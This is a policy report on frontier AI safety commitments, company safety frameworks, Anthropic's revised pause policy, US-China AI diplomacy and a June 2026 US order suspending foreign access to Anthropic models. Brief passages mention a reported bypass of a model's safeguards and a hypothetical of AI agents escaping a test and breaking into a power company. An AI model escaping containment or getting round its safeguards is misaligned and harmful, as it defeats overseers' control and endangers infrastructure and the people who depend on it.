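Sixteen companies from North America, Europe, the Gulf, South Korea and China signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Samsung and the Chinese developer Zhipu. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that others joined by February 2025, bringing the total to 20.

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy in an archive of AI policy documents, contains the full text. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit. The framework had to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless the company reduced them. In the extreme case, companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. This gives three yes-or-no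 tests:

1. Did the company publish a safety framework by February 2025?
2. Does the framework set thresholds for intolerable risk that somebody could check?
3. Does the company promise to stop if it cannot keep the risk below them?

For the first test, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, listed twelve companies with published frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Ten were among the original 16 signatories, and the other two, Magic and Nvidia, signed after Seoul. The six original signatories not on the list were IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral, Samsung, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. xAI had published only a draft when the Paris summit opened.

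Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published frameworks before they signed, so this promise required little of them. But Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, G42 and xAI all published theirs in the first half of February 2025, just before or during the Paris summit. The Seoul deadline very likely influenced that timing.

The second test depends on what counts as a threshold. METR found that every framework it studied in 2024 used capability thresholds, which describe what a model can do, such as help someone develop a biological weapon or carry out AI research by itself. A company that finds such a capability must add safeguards. The Seoul text allows thresholds of this kind, but they do not limit the risk that remains after the safeguards are in place. A stricter reader would want such a limit, for example a one-in-a-million chance per year of an accident that kills a thousand people.

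The table uses the looser meaning of "threshold" and applies the tests to the frameworks that companies published in 2025, except for Anthropic, which changed its policy in 2026.

| Company | Framework by February 2025? | Thresholds? | Promise to stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes until February 2026, and now only if it has a significant lead over rivals |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes, but it may relax safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous system without them |
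| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes for general release, but not clearly for development |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes, for risks it classes as critical |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | Yes for release, but not for development |
| xAI | Draft only | Yes, in the final version of August 2025 | No clear promise |
| IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | No | No published framework | No published framework |

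The third test covers only what companies have written. Their conduct is harder to judge, because a company that shelves a dangerous model may look the same from outside as one whose model was late or disappointing. Several developers delayed or restricted models in 2026 and gave safety as a reason, but outsiders usually cannot tell whether the company's own threshold led to the decision. Companies also choose the threshold, run the tests and decide whether the safeguards are good enough.

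### How outsiders score the companies

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) went beyond yes-or-no tests and scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries where accidents can kill many people. The scores were low, ranging from 8 to 35 percent. Almost no company set a numerical limit on acceptable risk or specified the capabilities that would make it pause development. The researchers estimated that a company could reach 52 percent by combining the best practices already present in the other frameworks.

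The study measures the quality of companies' documents, not whether anyone follows them, and its criteria are stricter than the Seoul text. A score of 35 percent therefore does not mean that a company kept 35 percent of its Seoul promises.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigned in 2023 for a pause in training the most powerful models, asks outside experts to grade companies on a wider range of safety practices. In its July 2025 index, Anthropic received the best grade, a C+, followed by OpenAI with a C and Google DeepMind with a C−. Meta and xAI each received a D, and Zhipu failed. The institute's support for a pause may have influenced which questions it asked. But Anthropic and OpenAI also had the highest marks in separate ratings that year by SaferAI, a French non-profit, so the order is more believable than the exact grades.

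Earlier commitments produced similar results. In 2023, companies made eight voluntary commitments on AI to the Biden White House. Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on their public disclosures about these commitments and found an average of just over 50 percent, with OpenAI highest at 83 percent. The average for protecting model weights from theft was only 17 percent. Public disclosure is a poor measure of that commitment because a careful company would not describe all its defences, so actual compliance is probably higher.

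### Was Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro late?

On 25 March 2025 Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, and soon extended access to free users. It did not publish a safety report until mid-April, and that report was short. A fuller one followed at the end of the month. In August, 60 British members of Parliament signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments.

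Google had told reporters that it publishes these reports when a model becomes generally available, and that it uses experimental releases to gather feedback. It also said it was keeping its Seoul commitments and that outside testers, including Britain's AI Security Institute, had checked the model.

The Seoul text supports Google on dates, since it set a deadline only for the safety frameworks. The companies also promised "public transparency" about how they carried out their commitments, and public reporting on what their models can and cannot do. The critics have the better argument about the purpose of the promise. A report lets outsiders object before many people depend on a model, and labeling a model experimental does not reduce its risks. The commitment gives the public very little if a company can delay a report by labeling the release differently.

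xAI is a clearer case. It had promised to finish its draft framework within three months of February 2025 and took about six. Meanwhile it released Grok 4, its leading model, in July without a safety report, and published one in August. The framework was late by xAI's own timetable.

### Why Anthropic weakened its promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was the first framework of this kind. The original 2023 version committed the company to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

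Anthropic argued that the world could become more dangerous if one developer stops while less careful ones continue. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors raced ahead. The new policy drops a firm promise but adds regular risk reports and a published plan for improving safety.

The change was less sudden than some headlines suggested, because since 2024 the policy had allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival crossed a danger threshold without equivalent protection. OpenAI added a similar clause in April 2025. The change made Anthropic's exception part of its main rule.

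A small example shows what must be true for Anthropic's argument to hold. Suppose three developers are close to building a dangerous model. Two each have a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster, and a more careful one has a 5 percent chance. If the accidents are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is about 23 percent when all three continue and 19 percent when the careful developer stops. Stopping therefore lowers the risk unless the careful developer makes its rivals safer by continuing, for example because they copy its safety methods or it persuades governments to regulate. Its presence would have to reduce each rival's risk from 10 percent to less than about 7.7 percent.

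The argument depends on whether Anthropic has that much influence, which nobody has measured. Competitors have copied its safety framework, which is some evidence of influence. But its models also push rivals to move faster, which could increase the risk they pose. Anthropic also has a financial interest in believing that its continued work makes the world safer.

The new policy seems to conflict with the Seoul promise not to develop a model whose risks the company cannot control, because that promise had no exception for competition. Anthropic could reply that the text lets companies define thresholds using "other relevant risk factors", which could include what rivals do. It could also reply that the text allows companies' approaches to "evolve" if they explain the reasons publicly, as Anthropic did. These replies are good enough to avoid a clear breach, but they would let any signatory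 drop the promise whenever it became a burden. The companies each made the same promise without agreeing what would happen if one of them broke it. In a repeated game, rivals keep cooperating only if cheating leaves them worse off, but here the companies that kept the promise were worse off.

### Two other voluntary schemes

The G7, a group of seven wealthy democracies, agreed a code of conduct for AI developers in 2023 as part of the Hiroshima AI Process. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, began collecting reports on it in February 2025. Companies answer standard questions, including how they identify risks, protect their systems and label AI-generated content, and the OECD publishes the answers.

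Twenty organisations took part in the first round of reporting, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Many of the others were Japanese. Meta and xAI did not report. All participants answer the same questions, so their reports are easier to compare than the Seoul frameworks, which have no common format. But the OECD does not check whether the answers are true. Unlike the Seoul commitments, the scheme also does not require companies to set thresholds or promise to stop anything, so a company can comply fully by describing modest precautions.

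President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) and other reports describe internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Trump called it "morally binding" and said he would appoint someone to oversee it.

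One of the main weaknesses of the Seoul commitments is that companies judge themselves. An outside auditor could fix this, but much depends on who chooses and pays the auditor, what the auditor may see and whether anyone publishes the findings. An auditor who works for the company and reports only to its board would give the public no new information. If each company still writes its own thresholds, an audit can show that the company followed its rules but not that the rules were strict enough.

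All six companies that signed the accord had already signed the Seoul commitments. Microsoft and Amazon also signed in Seoul but did not sign the accord, and neither did any Chinese, European or Korean developer. The accord is therefore an American arrangement, and companies elsewhere have no reason to treat it as a promise made to them.

### Will governments legislate if companies fail?

Voluntary promises are more credible when companies expect a law if they break them. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, welcomed the Seoul commitments but said they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures" (Tech Monitor, 2024). Csernatoni (2024) warned in *The AI Governance Arms Race* that summits could become a spectacle in which symbolic gestures hide the need for enforceable rules. Her criticism was fair for the governments' own texts, but companies' rush to publish frameworks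 in February 2025 shows that a voluntary deadline can change what they publish.

Even a believable threat of legislation may not stop a company from breaking its promise, because any law that followed would also apply to all its competitors. The company would keep the whole benefit of breaking the promise and bear only part of the burden of the law. The threat would also matter little to companies that already expect regulation whatever they do.

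In 2024, Computer Weekly asked the British government when it would push for mandatory commitments, and the government replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves". The Labour Party then won that year's election after promising binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models, but by September 2026 it had not introduced a bill. The Trump administration has preferred voluntary arrangements and opposed many state AI laws.

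The EU and California did act, both using ideas from the Seoul commitments. Companies that signed the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice must decide in advance what level of systemic risk is acceptable and must not proceed if a model exceeds it. Mistral has signed the code, so it needs a framework for any model with systemic risk, but METR found no published framework from the company.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers that train the largest models and have more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish a safety framework and follow it. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Publishing a framework is therefore no longer optional for most of the leading American companies.

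But the California law does not set the thresholds or require a company to stop. A developer may rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. In February 2026, Anthropic could therefore drop its promise to pause without breaking the law, and California can now hold it only to the weaker framework.

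## How do the United States and China pursue AI policy outside shared institutions?

The United States and China conduct much of their AI diplomacy in groups that one of them leads or in talks with each other. Both also belong to the United Nations, where neither controls the agenda.

### The UN panel and the Geneva dialogue

In 2024 the United States and China both worked through the UN. The General Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI in March and a Chinese one on helping poorer countries build up their AI in July, and each government supported the other's text. In August 2025 the Assembly created two bodies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, made up of 40 experts from every region, assesses the evidence. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments together with companies, researchers and campaign groups. Magliveras (2026), a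 Greek professor of international law, points out that neither can produce binding rules and that nobody at the UN is discussing a general treaty to regulate AI.

The American position had changed by the time the Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026. China and 116 other countries voted in favour, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate.

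The United States still attended the first dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, but sent no minister. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that a White House science adviser, Katie Strickland, spoke about adopting AI, economic growth and protecting liberty. The EU's representative asked for a credible, independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom. That week, at another UN agency's summit in Geneva, a Chinese research academy launched an initiative inviting organisations worldwide to pool their tests and benchmarks for AI models.

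In its first report, presented to the dialogue, the panel estimated that the United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, China about 15 percent, and everyone else 10 percent. The panel's chairs, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, made no policy recommendations because they thought that would politicise the evidence.

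The UN process may also be short-lived. The panel has a three-year mandate, but the Assembly has authorised only one more dialogue, in New York in May 2027. Unless it authorises another, there will be no dialogue at which to discuss the panel's last report.

Before the Geneva meeting, the organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank help with building AI capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. The United States and China have since each offered governments a version of that help.

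### Pax Silica

The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. The first seven countries to sign its declaration were the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026). Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) describes the aim as reducing global dependence on China.

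The declaration is a political commitment. Signatories encourage partnerships on "strategic stacks" of the supply chain, but they accept no quotas, deadlines or duty to exclude Chinese suppliers. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that the project also aims to give "trusted partners" access to the full range of AI technology, and that Washington had attached no licensing requirements to this.

The EU had still not joined in April 2026, when the Atlantic Council's *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security* described a grand transatlantic agreement on AI as unfeasible for the time being. It joined at a summit in Washington on 25 and 26 June, along with Germany and the Netherlands. Tanner and colleagues list seven other new members (Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, Greece, Kazakhstan and Panama), bringing the total to 24. Jewish Insider counted nine new members instead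 of ten, perhaps because Greece had already signed, as the Atlantic Council reported in April. Membership had reached 25 by August.

The Dutch and German signatures matter most for chips because the Dutch company ASML is the leading maker of the lithography machines that print circuits onto chips, and German firms such as Zeiss and Trumpf supply parts for them. But the declaration does not require any of these governments to restrict exports, and it does not change the EU's AI Act.

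At the June summit the United States and 34 other countries signed a separate statement on an AI Opportunity Partnership, committing themselves to pro-growth policies over strict regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration on regulatory policy* (2026). Although Washington says it rejects global governance of AI, an agreement among 35 governments on how lightly to regulate is itself a kind of international norm. The statement is no more binding than the summit declarations, so its effect will depend on whether officials in these countries cite it when their parliaments consider stricter laws.

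Tanner and colleagues summarised a discussion in which several participants asked what Pax Silica offers, because it has no public framework or plan. In July the State Department invited bids for three projects worth between $1 million and $50 million each, or at most $150 million in total. One planned project would track shipments of chips and minerals, starting with Panama's ports.

### Export controls on chips

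The United States has much more power over AI through its own export law than through Pax Silica. Since October 2022, companies have needed a licence from the US Commerce Department to sell China the most advanced AI chips or the equipment to make them. The rules also cover many chips made abroad with American tools or software, so a seller in Taiwan, where Nvidia's chips are made, needs American permission to send the best ones to China.

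Governments normally coordinate technology export controls through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 states that decides by consensus and includes Russia. The United States imposed its 2022 controls alone, which was faster and avoided a Russian veto. It then pressed Japan and the Netherlands to adopt similar controls on chipmaking equipment, and both did so in 2023, although the Dutch equipment maker ASML had opposed the restrictions. US officials later wanted European controls on components for ASML's machines too, according to the Atlantic Council.

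Some US allies have also faced limits on buying chips. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three groups. Close allies could buy chips almost freely, most other countries faced licences and limits on quantity, and rivals such as China faced strict controls or refusals. The rule put Greece, Portugal, Poland and the Baltic states in the middle group and other EU members in the top one, so EU leaders feared that chips could no longer move freely within the single market. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025.

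The United States' own policy towards China has been less predictable. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15 percent of their revenue from certain chip sales to China, and in December President Trump said he would allow sales of a more powerful Nvidia chip in return for 25 percent. In November 2026 the United States tightened its restrictions again, just before Trump met Xi Jinping, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The Atlantic Council found it unclear whether the controls are mainly for security, revenue or industrial policy. European leaders worry that a deal between Washington and Beijing could change any part of the policy.

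### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has chosen a more formal instrument, a treaty-based organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 states signed the agreement establishing it in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The signatories included Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Laos, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). Magliveras also lists Brazil, South Africa, Kenya, Serbia and most members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN).

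Magliveras, who analysed the treaty article by article, describes an organisation for civilian AI that aims to make AI more widely available, narrow the gap between richer and poorer countries, and address risks together. Its tasks include training, joint research, support for open-source AI, and aligning members' strategies, rules and technical standards. Members' clearest duty is to pay annual contributions. Companies and individuals may also contribute if the organisation's Council approves, so Chinese technology firms could help fund it.

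WAICO's Council decides by consensus where possible. Otherwise, a decision needs two-thirds of the members present and voting, and two-thirds of all members must attend. A single objector therefore cannot block a decision, whereas Russia can block the weapons talks. With 29 members, at least 20 would have to attend, and 14 votes would be enough if all 20 voted, though Magliveras gives the figure as 13. China could lose such a vote, but it hosts the headquarters and is the depositary, the government that keeps the treaty's official records.

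The treaty takes effect after only three ratifications, and a member can leave with a year's notice. Magliveras warns that an organisation of three members would defeat its own purpose. Eight more states, including Iran, Vietnam and Tanzania, signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro* reported that the treaty had 38 signatories by November and that, according to China's foreign ministry, China was the first to ratify it.

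Russia's government then accepted the treaty by decree. *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026), on the Russian business site Klerk.ru, gives 26 November as the date for both the treaty taking effect and the Russian decree, but the date probably applies only to the decree. Russia's acceptance would bring the number of ratifications to two, one short of the minimum. The signatories have already held a first meeting in Beijing, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*.

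Beijing presents WAICO as support for the UN. The treaty commits the organisation to the purposes of the UN Charter and to "convergence" with the UN's work on AI, and Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. The claim is plausible in law because states may set up specialised organisations outside the UN. WAICO also gives China a place to agree positions with a group that includes no G7 or EU member before UN meetings, as The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club* noted in October. The 38 signatories are about a fifth of the General Assembly, enough to matter but far from a majority. Magliveras thinks the organisation could have more influence if it wrote its own rules, because UN bodies with no rules to offer would find WAICO's hard to ignore.

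Xi opened an AI conference in Shanghai the day after the signing. He called AI development a "symphony of international cooperation" and warned against "overstretching the national security concept", a clear reference to American export controls. *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai*, a digest of Chinese policy commentary, also contrasts an open, inclusive Chinese path with an American one based on controls. But WAICO does not give its members a right to Chinese chips or models.

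Some experts in Tanner and colleagues' summary called WAICO "more of an optics exercise" and pointed to its lack of clear commitments. They also said that few African countries had joined, which seems wrong, because The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* counts ten among the first signatories. Their stronger point is that China helps other countries' AI industries mainly through the models its companies release for anyone to download, which governments can use without joining an organization.

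| | UN Global Dialogue | Pax Silica | WAICO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | General Assembly resolution | Political declaration | Treaty, apparently not yet in force |
| Participants | 193 states | 25 signatories by August 2026 | 38 signatories by November 2026 |
| Led by | El Salvador and Estonia (co-chairs in 2026) | United States | China |
| Main subject | AI governance in general | Supply chains | Access, training and common rules |
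| What participants must do | Nothing | Nothing legally | Pay contributions once they are members |

Governments can join both American and Chinese initiatives. Kazakhstan signed the Pax Silica Declaration in June and the WAICO treaty three weeks later. For a country with little AI industry, joining both is an easy way to keep two suppliers interested. That would become harder if either power required members to exclude the other.

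### The US-China channel

The two powers have also begun to deal with each other directly. During Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for warning each other about incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' almost identical accounts. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and said the two sides would next meet by November. China's State Council called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and said the two sides would meet in November.

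CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, Trump and Xi agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The Chinese account did not use the new term. This could cause a dispute if one side argued that an accident with an ordinary AI system was not a "super intelligence" incident. A precise definition of an incident would prevent this, whichever term they use.

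Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported on 11 November that Treasury Secretary Bessent had described the US-China channel in a speech as a way for either government to warn the other promptly. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA ‘sob controle humano’* reported on 19 November, when Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, that the channel's details were still unsettled. Neither government appears to have announced a formal session of the dialogue by early December. The two leaders expect to meet again that month at the G20 summit in Miami.

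Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed at their Shenzhen meeting that "humans should always be involved" in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) also cites a much less specific account from Xinhua, China's state news agency, in which Xi said only that the two countries should work together to keep AI "under human control". The firmest precedent is from November 2024, when President Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their published accounts.

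On the day of Bessent's interview, American diplomats in Geneva were opposing binding rules on autonomous weapons. The two positions are compatible if Washington objects more to treaties and outside supervision than to human control itself. Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that "we oppose any form of globalist regulation" (quoted in The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026). But an oral understanding that only one side has described in detail would be hard to enforce or even check.

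The incident channel could still be valuable. If AI agents from a Chinese laboratory escaped a test and broke into an American power company, Washington might mistake it for a deliberate attack. A quick message from Beijing could prevent a dangerous response, although a real attacker could send the same message. The channel will therefore work better if each side reports small incidents honestly before a large one happens. It also covers only two countries, so neither power would have promised to tell the Brazilian government if the escaped agents attacked a hospital in Brazil.

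### Eighteen days without Fable and Mythos

International agreements on AI cover testing, rights, reporting and weapons, but none requires a country to let foreigners use its companies' models. Foreign governments and businesses have mostly assumed that American developers would keep selling to them. In June 2026 the US government showed that it could stop those sales within hours.

Anthropic released its Mythos model in April to a small group of companies and agencies so that they could repair security flaws before others learned to exploit them. The model's hacking ability made access politically sensitive. In *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes to export American AI*, Kerry (2026) reports hearing foreign diplomats complain that the first participants were all American. In early June, after weeks of negotiation, Anthropic offered the EU access.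 It also released Fable 5, a version with stronger safeguards, to the general public.

On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) reports that the department gave the company 90 minutes. Anthropic suspended access for all its customers, including Americans, to be sure of complying. Few online services know their users' nationality, and Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised companies to consider whether they now need to check it.

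The legal basis was the department's export control powers, though Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) refers only to "national security authorities" and names no statute or regulation. American export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, which explains why the order covered people in California as well as in Paris. How the law applies to an online service is less clear, because the department had said in earlier advisory opinions that letting customers run software remotely is generally not an export of that software. The order ended before a court could settle the question.

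Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. The company had seen a demonstration that found a few minor, previously known software flaws, and it said that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a bypass. It argued that if every narrow bypass justified a recall, no leading developer could release a new model. Anthropic had a commercial interest in this account, and the government did not publish its evidence.

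If the safeguards were dangerously weak, American criminals could exploit them as well as foreign ones, but the order did not restrict Americans. It would have been better suited to keeping a powerful tool away from foreign intelligence services. Even for that purpose it was too broad, because it treated a British hospital's security team the same as a Chinese spy.

The government eased its order in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a group of trusted American companies and agencies, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals on AI governance* (2026). On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the order. Fable 5 returned for users worldwide on 1 July, and Anthropic began working with officials to extend Mythos 5 to foreign partners.

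Commission vice-president Virkkunen called the cut-off "another wake-up call" for Europe. At the G7 summit in France, which began three days after the order, governments discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to the most capable models. According to Tanner and colleagues, many members of Pax Silica also wanted reassurance that they would keep access to American models. Pax Silica was supposed to share the full range of AI technology with trusted countries, but all six of Washington's founding partners had lost access to Fable.

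Kerry was acting US commerce secretary in 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed American surveillance of internet traffic. President Obama reassured Americans that the programme did not apply to them, which alarmed people elsewhere and led foreign customers to look for alternatives. Kerry thinks the June order did similar damage, because it treated allies as adversaries while the administration was trying to export American AI. He notes that 46 countries were already publicly funding about 135 projects to develop AI under their own control. Most of these projects must have begun before June, so they reflect earlier distrust, which the order could strengthen.

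The EU joined Pax Silica on 25 June, while the order was still in force, which shows how limited its alternatives were. It had probably been preparing the decision for some time, but a government that depends on a supplier often has more reason to move closer to it than to leave.

The United States continued to control access to AI models after July. At the government's request, OpenAI first released its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners, and in September the White House asked developers not to give Britain's testing institute new models until American officials had reviewed them. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) predicts that the government will go further and allow different countries different versions of the same model. That would resemble the abandoned Diffusion Rule, but it would limit what a model can do instead of how many chips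 a country can buy.

### Weaponised interdependence

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman described this kind of power in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). They argued that many networks grow around a few central hubs, and that a state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or cut others off (the "chokepoint effect"). Economists had often expected trade and communications networks to spread power instead, because every participant depends on the others. Farrell and Newman's main examples were the internet and SWIFT, the messaging system banks use for international payments, which disconnected Iranian banks in 2012 under European and American pressure.

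To restrict foreign access to a technology, a state needs a hub within its jurisdiction and institutions able to use it. The United States had both in June 2026. Customers in many countries reached Fable through one American company, Anthropic, and the Commerce Department had the legal power and the staff to give it orders. Chips are a similar chokepoint, but restrictions on them take longer to have an effect. A Chinese data centre that loses access to new Nvidia chips can keep running its old ones for years, whereas a customer cut off from an online model loses the use of it at once.

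Online models also make surveillance possible. Anthropic kept Fable customers' data for 30 days to detect attempts to bypass the safeguards. It had a sound safety reason, but the company holding the records must obey American courts and security agencies. There is no evidence that officials used the records in this dispute.

This kind of power weakens if customers have good substitutes. If Anthropic was right that GPT-5.5 could do the same work, its foreign customers could have switched to that model, although Washington could have restricted it too. Washington cannot recall models with published weights. Several of the best such models are Chinese, and Tanner and colleagues report that some companies now use Chinese models alongside or instead of American ones.

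A brief cut-off can have lasting effects. Suppose an American model is worth €1 million a year more to a European company than the best alternative, and suddenly losing access would cost the company €5 million. The American model is the better choice only if the chance of losing it in a given year is below 20 percent. If the company relies on the model so heavily that a cut-off would cost €20 million, the threshold falls to 5 percent. These numbers are illustrative, but the customers most dependent on a model probably have the strongest reason to leave or pay for a backup. A backup lowers the cost of a cut-off, so it reduces what Washington can gain by threatening one.

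China has its own chokepoint because it refines around 90 percent of the world's rare earths, metals used in magnets, motors and much chipmaking equipment. In October 2025 Beijing announced export rules on rare earths that covered goods made abroad with Chinese material, much as American chip rules apply to goods made abroad with American technology. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea, Beijing suspended the rules for a year. Pax Silica's work on minerals is meant to reduce dependence on Chinese rare earths, and China is investing in its own chips to depend less on American ones.

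Few smaller countries have a comparable hub, such as ASML in the Netherlands, that they could threaten to cut off access to in return. For most of them, continued access to AI depends on decisions in Washington and Beijing that no treaty limits. Trade law would give them little help, because WTO rules contain national security exceptions, and challenging a government's use of them would take years.

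## What happens to an agreement when a major power leaves or never joins?

Agreements on AI are too new for us to know how the loss of a major power would affect them, but trade, climate and arms control have a longer record. Some agreements in those fields continued without the power that left. Others remained formally in place but lost most of their effect, and a few ended.

### Agreements that carried on

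Twelve countries signed the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement, in February 2016. To take effect, it needed ratification by all 12, or by at least six that together produced 85 percent of the group's GDP. The United States produced about 60 percent, so it could block the agreement alone. President Trump withdrew the United States on 23 January 2017, saying that he wanted to protect American workers and preferred deals with one country at a time.

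After the United States left the Trans-Pacific Partnership, the other 11 governments rewrote the agreement, with Japan leading the talks. They suspended 22 provisions, many of which American negotiators had demanded, such as longer copyright terms. They also dropped the GDP condition for entry into force. The new version took effect on 30 December 2018, and Britain joined in December 2024. The agreement worked without the United States because members gained from lower tariffs among themselves, which American exporters did not get.

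The Paris climate agreement of 2015 has survived two American withdrawals. It lets each country choose its own target and has no penalty for missing it. President Trump announced the first exit in June 2017, citing an unfair economic burden, but a mandatory waiting period delayed it until November 2020. The United States rejoined under President Biden three months later. Trump ordered the second exit in January 2025 for similar reasons, and it took effect a year later.

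No other country had followed the United States out by then. The remaining parties had worked out detailed rules for the agreement in 2018, while the first US exit was pending. After the second exit, Germany's environment minister called the United States "alone with its stance on climate change", according to Inside Climate News' *Climate Cooperation Will Suffer as the U.S. Disengages From International Commitments*. He pointed to new alliances on carbon markets that governments had formed at the 2025 climate conference in Brazil.

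The Paris agreement may have lasted because leaving brings little advantage. A government that dislikes its obligations can set a weak target or set one late, and most countries missed the February 2025 deadline for new targets. The UN Environment Programme estimated in 2025 that the American exit would cancel about 0.1°C of countries' pledged progress on limiting warming.

### Agreements that lost their force

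The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, the predecessor of the Paris agreement, set binding emission limits for industrialised countries. The United States signed it, but President George W. Bush rejected it in March 2001, saying it would hurt the American economy and exempted developing countries such as China and India.

The Kyoto Protocol could take effect only after 55 countries ratified it, including industrialised countries responsible for 55 percent of that group's 1990 emissions. The United States accounted for about 36 percent and Russia for 17 percent, so the others could reach only 47 percent without them. Once the United States refused to ratify, the protocol could not take effect without Russia. The EU and its partners kept Russia, Japan and Canada interested by offering generous credits for forests that absorb carbon. Russia ratified in November 2004, and the protocol took effect the following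 February.

Canada announced its withdrawal from the Kyoto Protocol in December 2011. Its emissions were far above its target, and its environment minister said that compliance would cost 14 billion Canadian dollars and the protocol could not work without the United States and China. Japan and Russia refused targets for the second period, from 2013 to 2020, which left less than 15 percent of world emissions covered. The amendment creating the second period did not take effect until the last day of that period.

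Even so, Igor Shishlov and colleagues found in 2016 that all 36 countries that fully participated in the first period complied, nine of them by using credits from abroad. The record looks perfect partly because the countries most likely to fail had stayed out or left.

A major power can disable an agreement without leaving it. The United States is still a member of the World Trade Organization, but by blocking new judges, it has kept the Appellate Body from hearing appeals since 11 December 2019. About 130 members have backed proposals to fill the seats, but appointments need consensus.

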